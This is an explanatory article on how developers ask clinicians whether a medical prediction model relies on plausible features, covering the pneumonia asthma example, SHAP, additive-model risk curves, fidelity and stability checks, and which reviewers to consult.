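# Asking clinicians whether a medical prediction model relies on plausible features

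## What a plausibility review is and why it is done

In a plausibility review, the developers of a medical prediction model show clinical experts which variables the model uses, and usually something about how it uses them, and ask whether this fits medical knowledge. Some reviews are very small. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026) describes a model that tracks the risk of death after a stem-cell transplant. One physician with more than thirty years of experience reviewed the model's risk curves and explanations for 20 patients and found many of the rises in predicted risk clinically plausible.

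### From patient records to a model

These models learn from the records of past patients. Each record contains features, which are input variables such as age, heart rate or a history of diabetes, and an outcome for the model to predict, such as death in hospital. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Developers set some patients' records aside for testing, because a model can fit its training data closely and still predict poorly for other patients.

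The best-known example comes from a pneumonia project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

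Feature selection is the choice of which candidate variables a model keeps. At Pittsburgh, clinical experts first picked 46 of the database's more than 250 variables, each with a known or suspected link to death from pneumonia. For the logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted into a probability), the team then tested each variable for an association with death, and added and dropped variables by a significance rule until 20 remained. The neural network used all 46. Developers can also use trained models to select variables. *A machine learning–based triage system for systemic EBV-positive T/NK cell lymphoproliferative diseases* (2026) describes a model for a group of childhood blood disorders. Its developers cut 58 candidates to 7, partly by counting how often each one ranked among the ten most influential over 2,100 model runs.

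One reason to let experts choose a model's features is that they can select well-established risk factors. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* (2022) argues that a model built on such factors is likely to hold up better on other datasets, though it presents this as an expectation, not a result. However, if experts admitted only known risk factors, the finished model's use of them is unsurprising and shouldn't count in its favor.

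Developers usually report a model's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. For example, a model might predict risks of death of 40% and 15% for two patients who died, and 20%, 10% and 5% for three who survived. It ranks the patient who died higher in five of the six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC depends only on the ordering, so it doesn't show which features produced that ordering or why those features are associated with death.

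### The asthma rule

The Pittsburgh project aimed to find pneumonia patients whose risk was so low that doctors could safely treat them at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers could train. On one of the project's datasets, the network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use the network on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

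One of the competing models consisted of if-then rules that anyone could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so this looked absurd. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting, and they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk from the start, often sending them straight to intensive care. As a result, fewer of them died. The rule accurately described what had happened in those hospitals, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people.

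The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural network had certainly found it too. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they could not look inside the network for other problems of the same kind. For example, Caruana and colleagues imagine that pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and so also appear to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single weight that a person could find and change.

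In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer type of model. It gives each feature its own risk function, a curve showing how predicted risk changes with that feature's value, and adds these functions together with a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared. Asthma again appeared to protect patients, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had missed.

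The older part of this story is well known but thinly documented. The asthma rule comes from Caruana's later accounts. It does not appear in Cooper and colleagues' paper or in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule-learning system. The 2015 analysis confirms that the pattern is in the data. The intensive-care explanation is probably right, but it is less certain and was itself a judgement of plausibility. The 46 features record patients' condition around admission, not their later treatment, and neither of Caruana's accounts describes a check against treatment records.

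### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Some numbers make the mechanism easier to see. All of those in the table are invented.

| Invented patients | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 16 of 100 died (16%) | 61 of 1,000 died (6.1%) |
| Without asthma | 40 of 1,000 died (4%) | 880 of 8,000 died (11%) | 920 of 9,000 died (10.2%) |

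Patients with asthma died more often than the others within either kind of care, but less often overall, because nine in ten of them got intensive care and only one in nine of the others did. A model meant for use before admission has no feature for the care that comes later, so it can learn only the overall death rates in the last column.

The model's prediction would also hold for held-out patients from the same hospitals, because those with asthma received the same intensive care and about 6% of them died too. A model using asthma alone would score an AUC of 0.52 if it treated asthma as protective and 0.48 if it treated asthma as harmful, so the test favours the dangerous version. If doctors then followed the model and kept all 1,000 asthma patients at home, and 25% of them died there (another invented figure), there would be 250 deaths instead of 61. No one could have detected this from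 the held-out patients, because all of them were in hospital.

Cooper and colleagues had seen the general problem, if not this instance of it. They stated that their project needed to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and they called accuracy probably "a necessary, but insufficient, condition" for a useful tool. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) adds that if developers included another feature highly correlated with asthma and retrained the model, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. Splitting the invented patients by type of care has that effect. Intensive care itself could not be the extra feature, because nobody knows yet whether the patient will receive it when the prediction is needed, and using it would be label leakage.

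### What developers want from a review

Some reviews look for errors in the data. Caruana and colleagues noticed that their pneumonia model's risk function for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute, and found that the data had no patients in that range. The database listed heart rate as zero for 91% of patients, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had recorded it. Spotting a curve like that takes hardly any knowledge of pneumonia, and language models can now do some of the screening. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 read a pneumonia model of this type one curve at a time and flagged that the predicted risk of death falls once creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, passes about 5, when it ought to rise. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in prediction models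 and had a language model look for them by querying the models, without telling it that there were any. Its task included naming features that affect the prediction in a direction that contradicts medical knowledge.

Judging safety is a different job because it depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to keep the asthma pattern, since it makes the forecasts more accurate. A triage tool, however, must not contain it. A reviewer therefore needs to know the model's intended use to say whether the asthma curve is a fault.

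Other developers hope a plausibility review will win the trust of the people who will use the model. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), more than 87% of the participating professionals said that knowing the features' contributions is important. However, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review from November 2026, concludes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

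Finally, researchers may use a review to support a scientific claim, for instance that an unexpected feature points to something new about a disease. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) write in *Interpretable machine learning* that relationships found in a model are generally not causal, but can suggest causes to test with other methods and experiments.

These aims conflict more than developers tend to admit. Finding a surprising feature helps a team that is looking for errors but is a setback for one trying to build trust in the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, similarly distinguishes developers, who want explanations in order to debug a model, from users, who want to know whether they can rely on its output. A team that has not decided beforehand which aim it is pursuing can present almost any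 verdict as a success.

### The usual claim

Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make the common argument that clinicians are reluctant to trust a model with thousands of inputs. They trained neural networks on American health records to predict, among other things, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer 6 to 18 months ahead. The full pancreatic model used 5,427 features and had an AUC of 0.834. To shorten the list, they used a training procedure that switched features off where it could, then removed more one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the AUC least. This left 83 features and reduced the AUC only slightly, to 0.826.

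The 83 features include age, sex, diabetes, pancreatitis, pancreatic cysts, abdominal pain and smoking, all known risk factors. Because the lists for pancreatic and liver cancer match known risk factors well, the paper concludes, "clinicians gain higher confidence in our models." It describes no survey or interviews to support that. It also calls some of the other features "novel", including those associated with hypertension, high cholesterol, kidney function and the frequency of clinical visits. Since the paper treats familiar features as support for the model and unfamiliar ones as discoveries, it is unclear what list would have counted against the model.

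Researchers still make this argument. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* (2026), a Brazilian study, reports that some of its model's most influential features agree with criteria drawn up by experts, and says this increases confidence that the model is capturing heart failure "rather than artefacts of coding or noise." *Identifying predictors of student depression through validated machine learning pipelines* (2026) makes the converse argument that when importance scores contradict well-established clinical relationships, what the model has learned may be unreliable, however well it performs. The asthma rule fits this only in part, because it was reliable as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients as before.

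### Three questions inside the word "plausible"

Much of the trouble with plausibility reviews comes from treating three questions as one: whether medicine already links the feature to the outcome, whether the model uses the feature in the expected direction, and whether it does so for the expected reason.

Asthma is a familiar predictor in the pneumonia model, but its effect has the wrong direction. The experts had included it among the 46 variables because it was familiar. Jia and colleagues' lists bear only on familiarity, because they show which features were selected but not the direction of each feature's effect. A model in which smoking *lowered* the risk of pancreatic cancer would produce the same list as one in which smoking raised it.

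The question about reasons is harder, and a feature can pass the other two checks and still fail this one. Blood urea nitrogen is a test that can point to kidney damage or internal bleeding. In the pneumonia model, values below 30 carry low risk and values from 50 to 200 carry higher risk, as a doctor would expect. But most patients have a value of zero, because nobody measured it or because staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues interpret the low risk at zero as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. If so, that part of the curve reflects doctors' impressions of their patients, and it would mean something else in a hospital that tests everyone. The Brazilian model raises the same doubt because one of its most influential features is the echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Cardiologists will find that sensible, but it is a care-process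 feature, which records what staff did, quite possibly because they already suspected heart failure.

### Plausibility and fidelity

Reviewers see an explanation of the model rather than the model itself. The explanation might be a ranked list, a set of curves or a table of SHAP values (each feature's share of one patient's prediction, calculated using a rule from game theory). Clinical plausibility is how well what the model appears to rely on agrees with what clinicians believe to be true, while fidelity is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Clinicians can judge plausibility, but they can't judge fidelity because that requires experiments on the model.

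Plausibility and fidelity can each occur without the other. Lago and colleagues describe an image classifier that uses patient information in the background of the picture to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background is implausible but has high fidelity, and a safety reviewer needs to see it. A plausible explanation with low fidelity is more worrying. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that this may be the worst combination of all, and gives the example of a judge who reads a convincing explanation of a reoffending score and wrongly believes that it reflects how the model produced the score.

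Fidelity is hardly an issue for the additive pneumonia model, because the curves are the model. It is a real issue for a neural network, as Jia and colleagues show with a small example. A model computes the first feature minus the second, and a patient has values 1 and 0. Methods that divide credit for a prediction among the features compare the patient with a baseline. If both features are −1 at the baseline, the first feature scores 2 and the second scores −1. If both are 1 at the baseline, the scores are 0 and 1, so the ranking flips even though the model and patient are the same. Jia and colleagues prove that no scoring method can rule this out while also keeping three other reasonable properties, such as giving an unused feature a score of zero. A panel asked whether the top-ranked feature makes sense may therefore be judging the choice of baseline.

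A plausible explanation may not reflect what the model relied on. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined language models that answer clinical questions and cite medical concepts in support, and tested which of the cited concepts had driven the answer. Of the symptoms cited, 19.2% had done so, and the highest figure for any type of concept was 31.8%, for anatomy. These models write their explanations as text, which can be made up more easily than a SHAP value, so the percentages will not carry over to an ordinary risk model. Reviewers of either kind of model can still be misled, because a concept that played no part in the output can make medical sense. Lago and colleagues want an explanation method to pass a fidelity check before any medical expert evaluates it. One such check is to remove the feature that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes more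 than when any other feature is removed.

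## Preparing the features for reviewers

Before consulting clinicians, developers have to decide how to display what the model does. They also have to check that the display is accurate and would look much the same if they retrained the model.

### Forms of display

The table shows which of the three questions about plausibility reviewers can answer from each of five displays.

| Display | Familiar? | Expected direction? | Expected reason? |
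| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of names | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked list with directions | Yes | Only if the effect runs one way | No |
| Risk functions | Yes | Yes, value by value | Hints, from odd shapes |
| If-then rules | Yes, including combinations | For the group in the rule | Hints, from who is in the group |
| Single-patient explanation | Yes | For that patient | Hints, if reviewers can read the notes |

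No display settles the question about reasons, because the answer usually lies in how hospitals tested and treated their patients.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that adding importance scores to a list of feature names ranks the features but doesn't show whether higher values raise or lower predicted risk. Developers can add an arrow to show that risk rises with a feature's value, but for some features predicted risk is high at both low and high values. In the pneumonia data, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* that predicted risk was high for heart rates of 10 to 30 and again for 125 to 200. A risk function can show this pattern, but a single arrow can't.

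If-then rules describe groups of patients. RuleFit, a method that Padmanabhan and colleagues explain, trains many small decision trees, turns each path through a tree into a rule, and uses a regression to give every rule a weight. A rule might add 1.2 to the risk score of patients over 60 who have a certain category of chest pain and a certain pattern on the heart tracing. A doctor can picture these patients and recall how hospitals treat them, which is how the Pittsburgh doctors could explain the asthma rule. However, one patient can satisfy several rules with opposite effects, so the weight of a single rule doesn't show whether the rules together raise or lower that patient's score.

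Clinicians like explanations of single predictions, especially ones that give each feature a score. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care. Participants found feature scores easier to understand than if-then rules or examples of changes that would bring the patient below the alarm threshold. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals, and 12 of them ranked SHAP, a feature-scoring method, first. But both studies asked about tools for patient care. In Brown and colleagues' study, 30 of the 39 participants wanted to see only the top few features, which makes sense on a busy ward but would hide a fault in a lower-ranked feature from a reviewer.

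Clinicians can also like an explanation without it helping them catch errors. Barda (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of User-Centered Explanations for Machine Learning Model Predictions*, designed a display with the help of clinicians. It improved their opinion of the model but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions, though the sample was small. Similarly, in a much larger recent test of 3,735 case reviews, mostly on fraud and credit risk, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians predictions with explanations, choosing cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. The study had no comparison without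 explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed to this.

A full set of risk functions is probably the best starting point for finding faults, with rules or single patients added where a curve looks odd.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP values show how far each feature moves one patient's predicted risk away from the average. Suppose the average prediction is 10% for all patients, 16% for those with the same creatinine as this patient, 15% for those with the same urea (another blood measure that rises when the kidneys fail), and 18% for those who match on both. Together, the two features account for 8 percentage points. SHAP divides these between the features by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in predicted risk from each addition.

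| Order | Creatinine adds | Urea adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creatinine first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 18 − 16 = 2 |
| Urea first | 18 − 15 = 3 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Creatinine would have received 6 points on its own, and urea 5. Because both partly measure kidney function, whichever is added second contributes less, and SHAP splits the overlap between them. Suppose the patient's breathing rate adds 5 points regardless of order. It would rank first, ahead of creatinine at 4.5, even though creatinine and urea together contribute 8.

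The ranking can even change while every prediction stays the same. Suppose the developers add eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine, and that it carries exactly the same information as creatinine. The three features have six possible orders, and the SHAP values become 2.5 for creatinine, 2.5 for eGFR and 3 for urea. Creatinine now ranks below urea instead of above it, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude from its low rank that the model neglects the kidneys.

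SHAP splits credit among correlated features because it averages over all the orders in which features can be added. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) warns that this split can be arbitrary, for example between creatinine and eGFR or between two measures of blood pressure. Published studies sometimes mistake the averaging for protection against correlation. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* (2025) describes its SHAP ranking as "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" (correlation among features) for this reason.

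Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight ways to treat a feature as unknown. The example above averaged over patients who match on the known features. This preserves the correlations in the data, but it can credit a feature that the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Another common method fills in the unknown features from randomly chosen patients. It gives no credit to unused features, but it feeds the model combinations of values that no real patient has. The second method is better suited to a plausibility review, which is meant to check what the model relies on. Developers should say which method they used.

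To rank features, developers usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values across all patients. This lowers the rank of features that strongly affect predictions for only a few patients. Suppose an immune disorder affects 1% of patients and raises their predicted risk by 20 percentage points. Its average absolute SHAP value is only about 0.4 points, so it ranks below a feature that moves every patient's predicted risk up or down by one point.

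### Additive models and partial dependence

In an additive model, the log-odds of the outcome are a sum of one risk function per feature:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + f₃(creatinine) + …

The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the log-odds are their logarithm. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. If a risk function adds 0.7 to the log-odds, the odds double to 2 to 9, which is a risk of 18%. For a patient at 50%, the same 0.7 raises the risk to 67%. Reviewers therefore need to know that the vertical axis shows log-odds, not percentage points.

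Anyone can recompute an additive model's prediction by reading one number off each feature's curve and adding them up. SHAP instead feeds altered patient records into a finished model and summarizes the outputs, and the summary can be poor without any visible sign. If an additive model also has terms for pairs of features, as the 2015 pneumonia model did, reviewers need to see those too, usually as heat maps.

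Because the curves are exact, reviewers can calculate how much a fault changes a prediction. In the version of the pneumonia model that Chen and colleagues trained, the heart-rate curve adds 0.22 to the log-odds of death between 38 and 125 beats a minute, where the data had no patients, and subtracts 0.04 at zero, the code for a missing value. The model would therefore give a patient with a recorded, normal rate of 80 about 30% higher odds of death than an otherwise identical patient whose heart rate was missing.

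A curve can match the model exactly and still misrepresent the patients. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of additive model on the same data and got similar accuracy from quite different curves. On intensive-care records, the curves built from decision trees showed a sharp drop in risk at one value of a blood-oxygen measure. The drop appeared because the database had filled in missing values with the average, and the patients with missing values were mostly the healthier ones. A smooth curve couldn't bend that sharply, so it didn't show the drop and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. A reviewer might well have accepted the smooth curve because it looks more medically plausible. Newer work such as *BAM* (2026) limits curves to simple formulas because free-form ones can be hard to interpret, but this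 could hide artefacts in the same way.

For models that are not additive, a partial dependence plot gives a rough equivalent of a risk function. The software sets every patient's age to 20, leaves their other features unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 30, 40 and so on. The average can hide opposite effects in two groups of patients, so it helps to also draw a separate line for each patient. Correlated features cause a worse problem, because the method creates impossible patients, such as 20-year-olds who have smoked for thirty years, and the curve includes the model's predictions for them.

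### Checks to run first

**Stability.** Developers can resample their data and see whether the ranking changes. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children in Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. From the 165 children in the training data they drew 100 bootstrap samples, each made by picking 165 children at random and allowing repeats. They calculated SHAP values on every sample and counted a feature as stable if it met three conditions:

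- it ranked in the top ten in at least 90% of samples;
- its average SHAP value varied by less than 30% (the standard deviation divided by the mean);
- its effect had the same direction in at least 85% of samples.

The five leading features passed easily. Each was in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples, varied by 12% to 18%, and kept its direction in 94% to 99% of samples.

The paper calls the ranking robust, but "repeatable" would be more accurate. All 100 samples came from the same 165 children, so anything peculiar to how these hospitals tested or treated children was present throughout. The asthma pattern, in a dataset of 14,199 patients, would probably have passed the same test. The paper doesn't mention retraining the model on each sample. Without retraining, the test shows only that the average SHAP values don't depend much on which children are included. One of the five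 features, respiratory distress, is a guideline reason for giving oxygen, so its rank would be stable in almost any sample.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model trained on resampled heart-study data, but ranked at the bottom in some others. Clinicians who saw only the first model would have approved a ranking that a different sample of patients could reverse.

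**Agreement between models.** Developers should also train other models of similar accuracy and compare their top-ranked features rather than their full rankings. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which concerns goods transport rather than patients, found that the rankings of all 47 features correlated at 0.83 to 0.98 between models, largely because most features barely mattered in any of them. The most important features still differed substantially between models. Even two training runs of the same neural network typically shared only two or three of their top five features.

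In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature without ties. If two features are interchangeable, some training runs will produce models that rely more on one, and others will produce equally good models that rely more on the other. A ranking that reflects each model must therefore swap the two features between runs. Keeping their order fixed would make the ranking wrong for some models, so the only stable alternative is to leave them tied. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 training runs and reporting ties.

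That is good advice for a scientific claim about which variables carry information. It suits a safety review less well, because the hospital will install one model and the average may not describe it. Reviewers should see that model's features, along with each feature's range of importance across equally accurate models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes several methods for calculating these ranges.

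Correlation between features can distort the direction of their apparent effects as well as their ranks. A regression with two nearly identical features can give one a weight of +3 and the other −2, and predict about as well as if each had +0.5. A reviewer would reject the −2 as medically implausible, though the joint effect of the pair is correct. *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning* (2026) therefore warns against interpreting even the sign of such a contribution physiologically. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing models that each contain only one of the correlated features, as *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (2026) does with body mass index and waist measurements. A simpler solution is to show reviewers the correlated features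 as a group with a combined SHAP value.

**Fidelity.** Some fidelity checks are too easy to pass. Bergomi and colleagues report that SHAP agreed with their model's output in 50 of 50 cases, and an explanation built from small decision trees agreed in 48 of 50. But SHAP values add up to the prediction by construction, so full agreement is weak evidence that the right features got the credit. A better test is to remove features in order of rank and measure how quickly the predictions change. Developers need this test even when the ranking is stable. On one dataset in *φ-Table* (2025), the SHAP ranking hardly changed with sample size, yet the explanation's fidelity was weaker than on several other datasets.

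### What goes on the sheet

Reviewers can't judge a curve unless they know exactly what the feature records. This invented entry is for a model trained on 10,000 patients.

| Item | Entry for one feature |
| --- | --- |
| Feature | Highest creatinine (kidney function) |
| Units and normal range | mg/dL; 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Time window | The 24 hours before the prediction |
| Missing values | 2,200 patients had no test; the model treats them as a separate category |
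| How staff recorded it | Laboratory result; a doctor must order the test |
| Patients in each range | Below 0.6: 420; 0.6 to 1.2: 5,610; 1.2 to 2: 1,290; 2 to 5: 430; above 5: 50 |
| Correlated features | Urea, eGFR |

Several professionals interviewed by Haas and colleagues could not understand the SHAP axis until someone explained it, and participants asked for normal ranges. Developers often rescale features before training, so they need to convert them back to the original units for reviewers. Coppola and colleagues trained their model on age-adjusted scores but ran their SHAP analysis in the original clinical units. For children, the sheet should also give the normal range for each age group.

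Reviewers need to know the time window each feature covers. "Heart rate" could mean the latest reading, the lowest in four hours or the average over a whole stay, and a whole-stay average may include hours after the prediction. *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* (2026) is a good example. It states that the inputs are readings from one moment and that the prediction is for 75 minutes later, because inputs taken at the same time as the outcome would raise a suspicion of leakage. It also reports the correlations among its features.

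*Missing values.* The sheet should give the share of missing values for each feature, because an overall figure can mislead. Coppola and colleagues put missing data at under 2% of observations, yet fewer than 40% of the children had complete results for procalcitonin, a marker of infection. How gaps are filled matters as much as how many there are. In the intensive-care data, 60% of patients had no value for the blood-oxygen measure, and Chen and colleagues show that filling in the average, about 323, produced a false dip in predicted risk around that value. The model therefore rated patients whose true value was near 323 as safe when they were at elevated risk. More sophisticated methods did no better, because they filled in values that were too low for the untested patients, who were mostly healthy, and so spread the distortion over a wider range. Giving missing values their own category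 avoids this and lets reviewers see what the model predicts for untested patients.

*How staff recorded it.* In the same data, urea was more likely to be missing when a patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors ordered fewer blood tests for patients without a fever. Unless the sheet says that a doctor must order the test, a cardiologist or nurse may not think to ask whether the curve reflects the result or the decision to order it.

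*Patients in each range.* The number of patients in a range helps determine whether a fall in risk there, like the one GPT-4 flagged at creatinine values above about 5, deserves a long discussion. If 8 of the 50 patients with creatinine above 5 in the invented sheet died, the observed death rate is 16%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%. Where there are no patients, developers should leave a gap in the curve. A line drawn across the gap, like the one between heart rates of 38 and 125, encourages reviewers to look for a medical explanation for a shape the software drew without data.

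## Choosing reviewers and putting the question to them

No single profession can judge every line of a feature sheet. A kidney specialist knows what a creatinine of 3 means for a patient, but may not know that one ward repeats the test only when someone is worried. Developers need reviewers with different kinds of knowledge, and need to ask each reviewer questions that reviewer can answer.

### Who knows what

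Specialists know how a disease works and what research has found about it, so they are the people to ask whether a feature is a known risk factor and which way its effect should run. But they can still approve a feature that the model should never have had. In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024), a panel of oncologists rated 27 features for their relevance to prescribing chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer. Three of the features with the top rating were the success of the first treatment, the appearance of a new tumour and the number of days until it appeared. None of this information exists yet when a doctor chooses the treatment. The oncologists were asked only about relevance, so their ratings weren't wrong. The researchers noticed the problem and dropped the three features from their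 recommended set.

Nurses know why and when staff record an observation. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, a preprint from Columbia University, list twelve things that developers should not assume about nurses' records. Several of them would change how a reviewer reads a risk function:

- A nurse may measure a patient's oxygen level before turning up the oxygen supply and again afterwards, and file both readings under the same hour.
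- Some hospitals have nurses chart only abnormal findings, while others make them confirm each normal one. An empty field probably means "normal" in the first kind of hospital but not in the second.
- Some electronic forms won't let a nurse continue without entering a value, even if the question doesn't apply to the patient.
- A gap in one patient's record may mean that the nurse was next door dealing with a cardiac arrest.

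A doctor who doesn't know these things may look for a physiological reason for a pattern that comes from charting rules. The list is based on its authors' experience, and they don't measure how often such mistakes spoil a model.

For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribers, nearly all physicians, about CONCERN, a tool that predicts deterioration from nursing records. One of its five groups of features is how often nurses write notes. A physician liked the general idea of using nurses' records, having been trained to "trust your nurses". A nurse objected that nurses write notes once a shift, at the end, "whether or not there is a significant event". The feature may still predict well on other wards, but only the nurse's remark gives the developers something to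 check. Some nurses also said they had changed their charting, or would, to make the score match their own impression of the patient. That would change what the features mean once the tool is in use, and a panel of physicians probably wouldn't think of it.

Asking nurses about a tool's output is less useful for finding faults, because their answers don't show which feature is responsible. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (2026), 16 of 55 nurses said that a tool for predicting pressure ulcers gave higher risks than they would, 16 said it gave lower ones, and five of these nurses said both. The oncology nurses in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* (2026) wanted to know what factors a model uses and to have clinicians involved in developing it, so some nurses would probably be willing to review a model's features.

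Data staff know how a value entered on a screen ends up in a column of the dataset. Rossetti and colleagues imagine a hospital where everyone knows that ward "10 North" treats cancer patients, so developers count anyone who had a bed there as a cancer patient. Then a pipe bursts, and the cancer patients are moved to 10 South for two months. An oncologist would find "cancer patient" a plausible feature, and only someone who knew both the definition and the ward's history could spot the error.

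Finding the most important problems often takes more than one of these people. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of a paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They had an AI agent search medical notes for features that predict traumatic brain injury in children, to help decide who needs a CT scan. The first model had an AUC of 0.92, and one of its five features was a "brain bleed". This feature makes medical sense, but doctors usually learn about a bleed from the scan. The team investigated and found that many of the children had come from other emergency departments with the diagnosis already made. They removed every child with earlier scan results from the data, and the next model had an AUC of 0.90.

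That team reviewed its own model, which is fine for finding faults. A team that wants an independent assessment needs reviewers who had no part in choosing the features.

### What clinicians look for

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, followed the design of a tool for patients with brain haemorrhage at a Zurich intensive-care unit. The tool predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain after the bleed. The developers displayed SHAP values that changed over time so that clinicians could understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether the result was plausible for the particular patient. One senior doctor said, "I am not a mathematician," and wanted to know what the team had done on the day the risk rose and whether the patient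 had gone on to develop the condition.

They also trusted features they already knew. One doctor accepted the standard severity grades but suspected that the white blood cell count was "just a random correlation". Another found it hard to trust a model that kept using creatinine without support from the literature, then wondered whether the link might be a new finding. With only 143 patients in the training data, it was reasonable to suspect a chance correlation. But a review form should let clinicians say whether they believe there is no link or just don't know of one. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that looking for confirmation can make clinicians miss what they could learn from a model.

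Only four of the study's participants were developers, although it is usually cited as covering 112 developers and clinicians. The figure of 112 is the sum of 95 survey responses, six focus-group places and eleven interviews, so it may count some people twice. The contrast between the two groups is believable, but it comes only from the focus group and interviews, all at one hospital, and so rests on far fewer than 112 people.

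More recent interviews support this. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units some correct alerts, each with explanations from two methods. For one alert, the first method named the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second left it out of its top three factors. The difference didn't much bother the participants as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 talked about trusting a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking.

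On a ward, it is sensible to tolerate a wrong explanation when the prediction is correct, because a nurse will check the patient anyway. In a plausibility review, that tolerance would lead reviewers to accept the wrong explanation. Developers who show reviewers single patients should therefore hide whether the prediction came true, at least until the reviewers have judged the features.

### Why "does this make sense?" gets a yes

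Suppose the Pittsburgh team had shown its doctors the asthma rule and asked, "Does this make sense?" The correct answer would have been yes, since the doctors could explain the pattern, but the rule was still unsafe to use. The question could be about the data, the disease or the use of the model, so a reviewer could honestly say yes with only one of these in mind.

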